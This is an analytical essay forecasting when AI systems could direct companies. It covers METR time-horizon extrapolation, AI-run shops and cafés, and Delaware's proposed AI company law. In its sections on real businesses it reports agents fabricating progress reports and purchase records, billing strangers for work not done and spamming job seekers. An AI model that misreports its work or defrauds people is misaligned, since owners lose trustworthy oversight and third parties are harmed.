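The task also covers only one part of directing a company. The models ranked options that people had devised, as VITAL was supposed to do for Deep Knowledge Ventures in 2014. They did not have to come up with a venture, decide how much to invest or rescue a venture that was failing.

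### From scores to a date

Extrapolating a trend to a date takes four steps:

1. Choose a measure that has scores for many models over several years.
2. Fit a trend to the best score at each date.
3. Set the score that would be good enough for the job.
4. Estimate how much harder the job is than the test, and raise the required score to match.

CEO-Bench fails at the first step because its scores cover too short a period and have changed between versions. It would also fail at the third because, without human scores, nobody can say whether a good enough result is $20 million or $200 million.

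METR's time horizon is a better candidate for extrapolation. It measures the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, so a model with an eight-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. Unlike simulated dollars, hours have the same meaning for every model, and a forecaster can at least guess how many hours a job requires.

According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post from the AI safety organisation that speaks as of March 2026, METR's horizon doubled about every 3.5 months in 2025. It then jumped at the start of 2026, although that measurement was unreliable. If the doubling continues, the wait is:

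Wait = *d* × log₂(*g* × *T* / *H*)

Here *H* is the horizon today, *T* is the task length the job requires, *d* is the doubling time and *g* is the horizon on the test divided by the horizon on the real job. The base-2 logarithm is the number of doublings needed.

Suppose the horizon was 16 hours at the start of 2026 and directing a company requires a horizon of 2,000 hours, or one working year. If AI systems perform as well on the job as on the test, the horizon has to grow by a factor of 125. That takes about seven doublings, or 24 months, so the horizon would reach 2,000 hours in January 2028.

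The choice of one year is arbitrary, since directing a company has no natural end point. But requiring five years of work instead of one adds only 2.3 doublings, or eight months, to the forecast.

### How much harder is the real job?

The length of a task is a poor guide to its difficulty if the work is hard to check. In a post, Redwood Research estimates that the time horizon is about 20 times longer than on METR's tests for software tasks that need few new ideas and let the AI system check its own work easily and cheaply. It thinks a factor of well over 100 is plausible. The post's author had expected a factor of only about four. On tasks picked at random from inside AI companies, the horizon seems to be two or three times shorter than on METR's tests.

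This is because an AI system can write a set of tests for its program, run them, fix what fails and repeat. It may make poor decisions, but the tests catch enough of them for the work to keep improving. This way, the author's agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on large software projects. On an AI research task that was already well optimised, a similar set-up made between a few days' and just over a week's progress. The agents were bad at finding good ideas, choosing among them and deciding how much time each deserved. These tasks are much closer to a chief executive's work than writing code is.

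Nobody has measured the gap for directing a company. If it were a factor of 20, the example would need another 4.3 doublings, or 15 months. But this assumes AI systems improve equally fast at both kinds of work, and Redwood Research thinks they don't. It suggests that judgement depends mostly on the first, general stage of a model's training, where progress may be two or three times slower than AI progress overall. If so, the doubling time for directing a company might be nearer to nine months than three and a half.

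Succeeding half the time is also far too low a standard for a company. If an AI system makes fatal errors at a steady rate, its chance of completing a task of length *T* is 0.5 to the power of *T* / *H*, where *H* is the length of task it completes half the time. To have a 95% chance of getting through a year, it would need a horizon of about 13.5 years, which is 3.8 doublings beyond a one-year horizon.

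| Assumptions | Doublings needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| One year of work, 50% success, no gap, doubling every 3.5 months | 7.0 | January 2028 |
| Five years of work instead of one | 9.3 | September 2028 |
| One year of work, horizon 20 times shorter on the job | 11.3 | April 2029 |
| The same, with 95% success | 15.0 | May 2030 |
| One year of work, horizon 20 times shorter, 50% success, doubling every 8.75 months | 11.3 | March 2034 |
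| The same, with 95% success | 15.0 | December 2036 |

The six dates span almost nine years, even though they all start from the same invented horizon of 16 hours. The doubling time makes the most difference, and it is the input for which there is no data for management. A forecaster would do better to draw each input from a range, as in the simulation described earlier, and use the result only for the competence step, since boards and legislators would still need time after that.

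Even the allowance for 95% success may be too small. Redwood Research expected that, by the end of 2026, AI systems would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on easily checked software tasks, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. If the error rate were constant, a 50% horizon of five years would imply a 90% horizon of about nine months. The much larger gap in Redwood's forecast suggests that success depends heavily on the kind of task, and that AI systems fail at some kinds even when they are short. An AI system managing a company might face such a task in its first week.

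The trend could also speed up. An AI system that notices and corrects its own mistakes can, in principle, keep working for as long as necessary, so each doubling of the horizon may come more easily than the last. Redwood Research thinks this is already happening with easily checked software tasks. If the first doubling took 3.5 months and each one after that took 10% less time, the 11.3 doublings would take 24 months instead of 40. Any number of doublings would fit within 35 months, so the forecast date for any threshold would fall before the end of 2028. A few years of data can look much the same whether doubling times are constant or shrinking, so the choice between these assumptions is largely a matter of judgement.

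### Slow feedback and no second try

Redwood Research divides tasks into three groups: those an AI system can check itself, those its developers can score but it can't check while working, and those that are hard for anyone to check. It thinks performance drops much more from the first group to the second than from the second to the third. Directing a real company mostly belongs in the third group. CEO-Bench belongs in the second, because the final cash balance is a clear score but the agent can't go back to day 1 and try another price.

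If that is right, CEO-Bench is a better guide to real management than software tests are, because it does not let AI systems quickly check their own work, which is what makes them so good at software. But developers can train models on simulated companies. Scores could then rise quickly because the models had learnt how simulated customers behave, with little effect on how they would run a real firm.

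Some management decisions do have fast feedback. An online shop can show two prices to different visitors and see within days which one earns more. When an AI system can't try a decision twice, it can simulate the results instead. In CEO-Bench, Opus 4.8 wrote a simulation of its customers to forecast its cash under several scenarios. Simulation works best when there are plenty of past sales to learn from, as with prices and advertising. A company considering buying its largest rival has very little comparable data, and will never find out what would have happened otherwise.

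Slow feedback also makes it hard for owners to tell whether an AI system directs a company well. Yan and colleagues could put a model and a set of rules in charge of the same company in the same market, but real owners can only compare their firm with others. Suppose annual returns at similar firms typically vary by 20 percentage points for reasons unrelated to management, and an AI chief executive adds five points. The average gain would be twice its standard error only after (2 × 20 / 5)² = 64 company-years. A group of 64 firms with independent results could gather that much data in a year, while a single firm would need 64 years. Owners of many companies could therefore learn much sooner than others whether AI direction raises returns.

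### What the tests leave out

Simulated companies cover some parts of directing a company much better than others.

| Part of directing a company | Coverage in CEO-Bench and CEO Arena |
|---|---|
| Setting strategy | Partial: the agent chooses customers, prices and investments, but cannot change what kind of business it runs |
| Allocating money | Good, for one small company |
| Hiring and dismissing senior people | None: the agent has no managers under it |
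| Answering for the results | None: the agent faces no owners, courts or regulators |

Chen and colleagues left out fundraising, security and legal compliance to keep each run affordable. They also reduced the product to a single measure of quality because they found no reliable way to evaluate an agent's ideas for changing the product. An agent can therefore spend money to improve NovaMind's software, but it cannot invent a different product or find out that customers want something else.

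None of the tests described here measures whether an AI system can keep good staff, calm a worried lender, notice that a manager is hiding bad news or win over a divided board. Companies have also begun to run tests with real money, which at least involve real customers and employees.

The agents in these simulations also make very few of the decisions that companies reserve for their boards. None of CEO-Bench's 34 tools lets an agent issue shares, take on debt, sell a subsidiary or buy another company. A very high score would be good evidence that an AI system could run a business unit within limits set by someone else, but much weaker evidence that it could make the major decisions that distinguish AI direction from delegation.

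## What has happened when AI systems ran real businesses?

Since 2025, a few companies have put AI agents in charge of real shops, cafés and online businesses, where they have to deal with customers, staff and suppliers. All of these businesses are small. The earliest experiment was Project Vend, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs had an AI agent sell snacks and other goods to Anthropic's staff.

### Project Vend

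In the first phase, in spring 2025, the shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office was a small refrigerator with some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. An agent called Claudius, based on the model Claude Sonnet 3.7, decided what to stock, what to charge and when to reorder. It could search the web, keep notes, message customers and change prices. Andon Labs' employees restocked the shelves and, without telling Claudius, acted as its wholesaler.

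The shop Claudius ran lost money. Anthropic recounts that when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sells for $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. After an employee questioned this, it announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days. It also briefly claimed to be a person and said it would deliver orders wearing a blue blazer.

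Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius now had a customer database, could always see what each item had cost, and could collect payment before ordering. It still could not pay suppliers, so a human checked every purchase. The business now rarely had a losing week, even as it expanded to New York and London. Anthropic thinks one of the most effective changes was making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. But customers had also grown tired of pressing for discounts, so the improvement was only partly due to better models.

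Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to set targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, each of which cost the shop the full price of a sale. Cash refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. On some nights the two agents talked for hours about "eternal transcendence". The business made money, but Anthropic suspects that Cash was a hindrance.

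Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. Both were ready to agree to a fixed price for a January delivery of onions until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Having one AI system supervise another is likely to give a company little protection if the two make the same mistakes.

Claudius also remained easy to manipulate. It offered an employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, and accepted a false claim about a staff vote. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test a machine in their newsroom, they talked Claudius into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt.

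Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counted seven vending machines at AI and related companies where agents made all the business decisions. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of the company's own account, says the best models could run one at a profit by the end of 2025. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told Lichtenberg (2026), in an interview for *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." This is the company's judgement of its own product, and it isn't backed by figures from machines that people ran.

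### A shop and a café

Andon Labs' next project, in April 2026, was Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by the AI agent Luna. The company signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000 and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the brand and the opening hours. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

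By September the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of running the model, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). At that average rate, the remaining $60,000 would last about seven and a half months, though some of the early spending must have been for opening the shop.

Accounts differ on how much power Luna has. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes it as effectively the chief executive, and Luna accepted the label "de facto CEO" in an interview with Sherwood News. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, says the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and takes strategic questions it is unsure about to a "Board" at Andon Labs. SFGate's reporter thought that humans still had to approve everything.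 A clerk who sometimes ignored Luna's instructions told IEEE Spectrum, "It's almost like I'm running the store", though he also called Luna a decent manager.

The shop's first dismissal, in August 2026, is better evidence than any of these descriptions. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that an employee had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written the attendance policy but lost track of it. Andon Labs told Luna to look up its own rules and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out. Andon Labs had raised the question, so it, rather than Luna, originated the decision.

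The company's café in Stockholm also opened in April, run by an agent called Mona that used Google's Gemini. Mona arranged the electricity, the permits for outdoor seating and the accounts with wholesalers. It then bought tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu needed and 3,000 rubber gloves, and on some days forgot the bread. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' explanation that Mona forgot old orders once they no longer fitted in its working memory.

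In its first weeks, the café sold more than $5,700 worth of food and drink but used up most of its budget of just over $21,000. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026) notes that much of the spending went on one-off costs. Andon Labs later replaced Gemini with a GPT model, according to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*. Someone from Andon Labs helps with the till and technical problems but visits rarely, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). The café was still losing money in November. On most days it made fewer than ten sales, and on many of those days the model cost at least as much as the café took in, according to Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026).

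The cost of the model would matter much less in a larger business. An agent that cost $60 a day would use up all the revenue of a café that sold ten $6 coffees a day, but only 1% of the revenue of a shop that sold $6,000 of goods a day. The café's losses are therefore weak evidence about whether AI direction would be profitable in a large company.

### Businesses that the agents devised themselves

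On November 30, 2026, Andon Labs let three of the newest models start five online businesses each. The agents chose what to sell, and each business had $1,000, a bank account, a website and a way to advertise. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required delivery within 24 hours (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, all 15 AI-run businesses had lost money after 77 hours, between $18 and $503 each. Together they made 12 sales totaling $826 and lost $2,742, not counting the cost of running the models.

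| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra ranked first because it spent the least. It also turned away a willing customer because it read the delivery rule too literally. A business that did nothing would have beaten all 15, so profit over three days is a poor measure of management. Fable's sales are more informative. It persuaded strangers to buy funeral programmes and energy reports for building permits. However, only 1.7% of people who clicked on its advertisements bought anything, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people.

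Agents with fewer rules behaved much worse. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave each of seven models $300 and a computer and told them to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing in 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done, Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam, and Muse sat idle for over 40 hours straight. The researchers cancelled the invoices, but an owner who had not stepped in might have faced fraud complaints.

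Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an earlier test in which the model took over a live iPhone app for 24 hours. It gained five users and no new revenue, and lost $447.

### Skyfall AI buys three companies

In July 2026 the start-up Skyfall AI announced that it would buy an existing software or e-commerce business for up to $1 million, let its AI run much of the business and double the revenue in six months. *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (Gil, 2026) reports that Skyfall had tested the system on the video game RollerCoaster Tycoon.

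On November 9, Skyfall AI announced that its "AI CEO", Steve, was running three businesses it had acquired. Monthly revenue at the first had grown 2.3 times over the last quarter. At the second, revenue had stabilised after five years of decline. The third had joined only a week earlier.

Skyfall is the only source for these results. It has not named the businesses, so outsiders cannot check their accounts, and it gives no revenue in dollars. Growth from $1,000 to $2,300 a month would fit the claim as well as growth from $100,000 to $230,000. Skyfall does not report profits either, and a business can raise its revenue by spending more on advertising than the new customers bring in. Steve had been running the first two businesses for only "over two months", so some of the quarter's growth may have come before it took over.

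Even if the figures are right, Steve does not direct these businesses. Skyfall says that a human owner sets the direction and makes business-critical decisions. The owner also writes rules for which actions Steve can take alone. For example, Steve might issue refunds of up to $30 and ask for approval above that. Skyfall now plans to spend $2 million on five more start-ups that would run "completely autonomously", which would require humans to have much less control than they do under the current arrangement.

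### When agents report on their own work

Evan Ratliff, a journalist, founded the start-up HurumoAI in 2025 and used AI agents as its staff, including its executives. He wrote in Wired that the agent serving as chief technology officer reported progress on user testing and the app's performance, but none of it had happened. The agents' memories consisted of summaries of what they had said and done, so an invented result could become part of the company's records.

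Other agents have made similar errors. Lichtenberg reports that Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that bought supplies for a Fortune conference, recorded purchases it hadn't made, then ordered everything the night before. Claudius's notes described a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place.

This is a problem for both owners and forecasters. A human chief executive who approves whatever an AI system proposes will often rely on the same system to report how its last proposal turned out. Bank records, stock counts and customers' complaints are harder for an agent to get wrong. Skyfall has promised public dashboards of Steve's work, which would be much more convincing if their figures came directly from the businesses' payment providers.

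### The cases compared

| Case | Size | Duration | Decided by AI | Kept by humans | Outcome | Degree reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase one | One office fridge | About a month | Stock, prices, reordering | Restocking, wholesale supply | Loss | Delegated decisions |
| Project Vend, phase two | Machines in three cities | Several months | The same, plus targets | Check on every purchase | Mostly profitable weeks | Delegated decisions |
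| Andon Market | $100,000 budget | Since April 2026 | Brand, stock, prices, hiring | Lease, employment contracts, review of dismissal | Loss | Delegated decisions, near de facto direction |
| Andon Café | Budget of about $21,000 | Since April 2026 | Hiring, suppliers, stock | Choice of model, some technical work | Loss | Delegated decisions, near de facto direction |
| Make Me a Million-Bench | 15 businesses, $1,000 each | 77 hours | Business idea, prices, advertising | Rules, budget, some tasks on request | All lost money | Arguably de facto direction |
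| Bottleneck Labs, seven models | $300 each | 72 hours | Nearly everything | Goal, budget, shutdown | No revenue, false invoices | Arguably de facto direction |
| Skyfall AI | Three small online businesses | One week to over two months | Daily operations | Direction, critical decisions | Revenue growth, by its own account | Delegated decisions |
| HurumoAI | One start-up | Months, from 2025 | Work within assigned roles | Founder started and stopped the agents' work | Invented progress reports | Delegated decisions at most |

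### What a forecaster can infer

AI systems have arguably already directed companies, if a company of any size counts and for any length of time. The agents in Make Me a Million-Bench chose their own line of business, and nobody seems to have overruled them. A rule that required twelve months of AI direction would exclude them. Andon Market could reach twelve months in April 2027, but the dismissal suggests that Andon Labs would still have to show that it had prompted few of the decisions.

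None of the cases yet meets the standard for competence set earlier. The vending machines, the simplest of these businesses, come closest. They went from losses to mostly profitable weeks within a year.

The eight rows are also not eight independent cases. Andon Labs was involved in five of them, so one flaw in its software could have affected all five. Promoters also chose which businesses to run and publicise. Skyfall needs a success to attract sellers, while Andon Labs can benefit even from failure, because mistakes such as an agent buying 3,000 gloves attract news coverage. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for Andon Market beyond marketing. But someone whose agent runs a profitable online shop has good reason not to tell competitors, so the public cases could make AI systems look worse than they are.

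Without a comparison group, it is also hard to know how much a loss should count against AI managers. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the models in Make Me a Million-Bench were competent, and that incompetent managers would make a profit within 77 hours in 1% of new businesses. The chance of 15 failures under incompetent managers would then be 0.99^15, or 86%. If competent managers would succeed in 10% of businesses, their chance of 15 failures would be 0.9^15, or 21%, and the forecaster should lower the 50% estimate to 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.86), or about 19%. But if competent managers would succeed in only 2%, because hardly any business makes money in three days, the estimate should fall only to 46%. Nobody ran the same test with 15 people given $1,000 each, so the forecaster can't tell which success rate is closer.

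### A more informative trial

A better trial would start with many similar businesses, such as online shops or the branches of a chain, that already have a few years of accounts. Researchers would randomly assign them to AI or human managers with the same budgets and powers. In a third group, an AI system could propose every decision and a human could approve or change it, which would show how often people change the proposals and whether the changes help.

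The number of businesses depends on how much their results vary. Suppose profit margins differ between businesses by a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the researchers want to detect a difference of 5 points between the AI and human groups. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about:

2 × (2.8 × 20 / 5)² = 251 businesses

Adjusting for businesses' past accounts can reduce the number needed in each group. If a business's margin one year has a correlation of 0.8 with its margin the next, adjusting for the earlier year removes 64% of the variance, and each group needs only about 90 businesses. Buying 180 at Skyfall's upper price of $1 million each would cost $180 million. A vending company with several hundred machines could run a version of the trial for a small fraction of that.

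The researchers should publish the measures of success in advance and report every business, including any that closed. Profit should include the cost of the models and of every hour of human help, and the value of the business at the end should count too. An outside auditor should take the figures from bank records and log who originated each major decision. The trial should last at least two years, with a rule for when managers can switch to a newer model. If they never switch, the trial will end up testing an obsolete system, but if they switch freely, it will test the method of management more than any one model.

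As a cheaper alternative, Petersson suggests letting an AI system run a shadow copy of a company alongside the real one. According to ZenML, Andon Labs has built "digital clones", which are repeatable simulations of real businesses. These could show where an AI system would have decided differently from the managers, but not how real customers, staff and rivals would have responded, so a company would still have to try some of those decisions for real.

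## What does the law allow, and can a change in the law be forecast?

In the experiments with real businesses, people kept some roles, such as signing the lease on Andon Market and employing its staff. A forecaster needs to know which of these roles the law requires people to fill, because companies can adopt some degrees of AI involvement today but others only after a legislature changes the law.

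### The natural person requirement

A natural person requirement is a legal rule that company directors must be human beings. Delaware's version matters most, because more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated there, according to Quinn. Under section 141(b) of its General Corporation Law, every board member "shall be a natural person". This excludes other companies as well as software, so a corporation can't avoid the rule by appointing a company that an AI system runs.

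The rule limits who can hold the office, but directors can take advice from almost any source. Section 141(e) protects them when they rely in good faith on the corporation's records, on reports from its officers and employees, or on outside experts chosen with reasonable care. The part about experts refers to a "person", so a director who relies directly on an AI system's valuation of a merger has a weaker claim to protection than one who relies on a banker's. The director could instead rely on the finance chief to check the valuation and present it as their own, but this wouldn't help if the director knows that the finance chief never reads what the system produces.

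Delaware courts let directors delegate work but not abdicate their responsibility. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held that Trans Union's directors had been grossly negligent in approving the company's sale at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute talk by the chief executive and without reading the merger agreement. It also held that section 141(e) did not protect them. A board that approved an AI system's merger proposal in the same way could expect the same criticism.

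It would probably not have to pay, though. Courts generally presume that directors acted in good faith and do not review their business decisions, as *AI In The C-Suite* explains. Since 1986, Delaware has also let corporations excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness. Bad faith is the main exception. To hold directors liable for neglecting oversight, the court requires a "sustained or systematic failure", a test it called "quite high", according to *AI Comes to the Board Room in a Black Box*.

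A board is therefore fairly safe legally if it reads an AI system's proposals and asks questions before approving them all, but not if it knowingly never looks at them. Although Delaware law doesn't forbid de facto direction, it gives directors a reason to spend some hours each month paying attention.

### Britain, Germany and Argentina

In the United Kingdom, the Companies Act 2006 requires only one director to be a natural person, so the others can be companies. Parliament voted in 2015 to ban most corporate directors, but successive governments did not bring the ban into force over the next decade. Section 173 of the Act also requires each director to exercise independent judgment, so a director who always adopts the AI system's proposal may be in breach even if the company does well. German law requires every member of a stock corporation's management board to be a natural person with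 full legal capacity.

Argentina may go much further. President Javier Milei sent its Senate a bill in May 2026 that would create a corporate category for businesses operated by AI, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). The Senate was debating it in June, as Perfil's *El Senado debate la nueva ley que permitirá crear empresas sin humanos* (2026) reports. The bill had not become law by late September, when ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) reported legal experts' warnings that Argentina would become a laboratory of "artificial impunity".

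For ordinary companies in Delaware and Britain, the four degrees of AI involvement stand as follows.

| Degree | Delaware corporation | UK company |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Lawful | Lawful |
| Delegated decisions within limits | Lawful if the board monitors them | Lawful if the directors monitor them |
| De facto direction | No outright ban, but inattentive directors risk liability | No outright ban, but directors must use independent judgment |
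| Formal authority | An AI system cannot be a director | An AI system cannot be a director |

### A company that must obey an algorithm

A corporation needs a board, but a limited liability company (LLC) does not. Its owners, called members, can arrange its management largely as they like in a contract called the operating agreement. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, saw that this could give software control of a company. He set out the method in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015):

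1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC must do whatever a particular algorithm determines.
3. The person withdraws and leaves the LLC with no members.

The algorithm still has no legal rights of its own, but it now controls a company that can own property, make contracts and sue. No human has the power to change the agreement.

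Critics have focused on the third step. Under the uniform act that many states have copied, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members. Bayern replies that the operating agreement can override this default rule, and that two LLCs could also own each other. The lawyer Matthew Scherer objects that legislators never meant to allow permanently ownerless companies and that courts should not read the statutes that way. Delaware's LLC law is also less favorable to such companies than the uniform act. If nobody owns the company, it is unclear who would go to court when it doesn't follow the algorithm's instructions.

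Most of these objections don't apply if the owner stays. The owner can then rewrite the agreement at any time, so the AI system, like a chief executive, keeps its power only as long as the owner wants it to. A human or a company would still have to hold the title of manager, because Delaware's LLC law reserves it for a "person", but the agreement could oblige that manager to follow the system's decisions. A private company of any size could probably do this now.

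Outsiders might still refuse to deal with a company that an AI agent runs with no human in charge. US banks generally have to identify an individual who controls a company before they open an account for it, and a lender would want to know whether a court would enforce such an unusual agreement. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) refers to a 2023 essay in *Science*, co-written by Nay, which argued that nothing in several states' laws clearly prevents an AI agent from operating a company this way. That is much less useful to a bank than a law that clearly allows it.

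### Delaware's draft bill

The Delaware House of Representatives' draft bill of June 2, 2026, would provide that permission, at least temporarily. It would create a new kind of company, the artificial intelligence company (AIC), and a supervised trial, known as a regulatory sandbox, in which to use it.

A committee with ten voting members would decide who can take part. The secretary of state would chair it, and the other members would include the attorney general and the chief justice. The secretary of state would have ten business days to review an application, and the committee would normally decide within 30 days of receiving it. Applicants could ask for exemptions from particular state rules, but the agency that enforces a rule could veto an exemption from it. Nobody could appeal the committee's decision in court.

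Only an entity already organised under Delaware law could apply, and it would become the sole member of its AIC. An individual would have to form an ordinary company first. The applicant would have to swear that it could shut the agent down, and prove that both it and the AIC had enough capital. The AIC would have to hold a minimum amount of cash, set by the secretary of state, and its assets would have to exceed its debts by more than that minimum. If the minimum were $250,000, an AIC with debts of $400,000 would need more than $650,000 in assets, including $250,000 in cash.

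The AI agent would be the AIC's legal manager. It would run the business, could decide to pay profits to the owner, and would have to record every action. The law would presume that the agent knew whatever it could work out from its training, and that it intended any consequence an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. The agent would have formal authority as defined earlier, but within limits under human control. Only the owner could change the company's stated purpose, retrain or replace the agent, or dissolve the company voluntarily.

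Some of the limits are tighter than the bill's supporters suggest. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC could sue at the agent's direction, but the draft allows only the owner to sue to enforce the AIC's rights. The draft also restricts each test to "counterparties", which it defines as entities, not individuals. Read literally, this would stop an AIC from running a shop like Andon Market. The drafters may not have intended that, since other clauses deal with consumer protection.

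An AIC would have a single owner, so it could not itself be a listed company. But a listed company could own an AIC and put a large business inside it. The bill would bar AICs from banking but sets no upper limit on their size.

The trial would also be short. If the governor signed the bill on July 1, 2027, the program would have to start by January 1, 2028, and would end 30 months after it started. If it started on the last possible day, it would end on July 1, 2030, when the whole act would also expire. A test lasting the full 24 months would have to begin by July 2028. The committee's final report could arrive up to six months after the last test, when the law that created AICs might no longer exist. Anyone forecasting lasting formal authority in Delaware therefore has to estimate the chance that both this bill and an extension or replacement become law.

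### Would the liability shield work?

Supporters argue that AI agents are already doing business and that the state should give them a legal form before trying to govern them. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC would give injured people a defined party to bring claims against, and that the activity would otherwise move offshore. Patrick Callahan, chair of the committee that proposed the bill, told its members that no party is clearly accountable when an agent causes harm, according to Spotlight Delaware.

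This overstates the gap in existing law. A business that uses an AI agent is usually bound by the agent's contracts, and people the agent harms can sue the business. The AIC would instead separate the agent from the business behind it and limit what the injured person could collect. The bill's main drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, describes this protection as the reason to join the trial. Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, also expects the new form of company to bring in fees if it succeeds. Company taxes and fees already bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. Nay has an interest too, since his company, Norm Ai, leads the partnership developing the framework.

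Critics disagree about whether the shield is too strong or too weak. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that it seemed too generous, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Jenkins (2026) reports in *Alternative Entities* that Ann Lipton, also a law professor, questions whether it would provide the intended protection at all.

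The draft's wording partly supports Lipton's doubt. Suppose an AIC has $1 million in assets and a minimum capital of $250,000, and it injures someone who wins $5 million. One clause protects the owner from the AIC's debts. But another requires the owner to add money whenever the AIC falls short of adequate capital, and a third lets the AIC's creditors enforce that duty. To meet the capital test, the AIC would now need more than $5.25 million in assets, so the injured person could argue that the owner must pay in over $4.25 million. If a court agreed, the first clause would give the owner very little protection. The owner could also be liable for its own conduct, such as choosing an agent it knew was dangerous.

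Legislators could fix this before they vote, but a stronger shield would attract more opposition as well as more applicants, and a weaker one might pass easily but leave the program with few users.

### Opposition in Washington and Ohio

The plan also has a powerful opponent in Congress. James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, on October 26, 2026. According to TechSpot, he asked for documents about safety assessments and industry involvement and warned that his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. The governor's office was reviewing the letter. Comer's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, complained of a "Lack of Transparency". The complaint has merit, because the draft exempts the records that participants submit to the state from public disclosure, and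 those records would include the best evidence anywhere of which decisions an AI manager had made.

According to Quinn, no legislator had introduced the bill by November 19, 2026. Cyndie Romer, a state representative working on the proposal, told Spotlight Delaware that the assembly would not consider it until 2027.

Ohio's House Bill 469, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in September 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient, deny them legal personhood, and bar them from serving as an officer, director or manager of any legal entity. Any such appointment would be void. The bill went to the House Technology and Innovation Committee. If it doesn't become law before Ohio's two-year legislative term ends on December 31, 2026, it will lapse, and a legislator would have to introduce it again.

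Even if the bill passed, it would do little to prevent AI systems from directing companies. A chief executive can sign whatever an AI system proposes without appointing it to any position, so there would be no appointment to void. It is also unclear how far the bill would apply to companies formed elsewhere, because US courts usually apply the law of the state of formation to a company's internal affairs. A law that prevented AI direction in practice would have to regulate how humans decide, perhaps by making directors pay damages when they approve proposals they have not examined.

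Ohio's bill is better evidence of where political opinion is heading. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws denying AI legal personhood between 2022 and 2024, although these might not stop an AI system from managing a company that people own. Federal action could help either side. *Gov. Evers Sends Letter to Wisconsin's Congressional Delegation* (Office of Gov. Tony Evers, 2026) opposes President Trump's call for Congress to override state AI laws. Such a law might block bans like Ohio's, while the legislation Comer has in mind might block Delaware's experiment.

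### From a bill to a probability

Forecasters usually estimate a bill's chances by starting with how often similar bills pass. US state legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025 and passed roughly one in ten. That group is too broad a comparison for Delaware's bill because it includes many bills that individual legislators introduced to make a point.

A forecaster can adjust for this using odds. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. Suppose support from the governor and secretary of state is eight times as common among bills that pass as among bills that fail. The odds then become 8 to 9, or a 47% chance. If the forecaster thinks the unusual vote requirement and the pressure from Congress together halve the odds, they fall to 4 to 9, or a 31% chance.

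The vote requirement is a smaller obstacle than it sounds. The bill needs three-fifths of each house, or 25 of 41 representatives and 13 of 21 senators, only because it imposes a tax and fees, including $1,000 a year on each AIC. Democrats, the governor's party, won 27 and 15 seats in 2024, so in that assembly they could have passed the bill alone, even with two defections in each house. However, the assembly that votes on the bill will be the one elected in November 2026.

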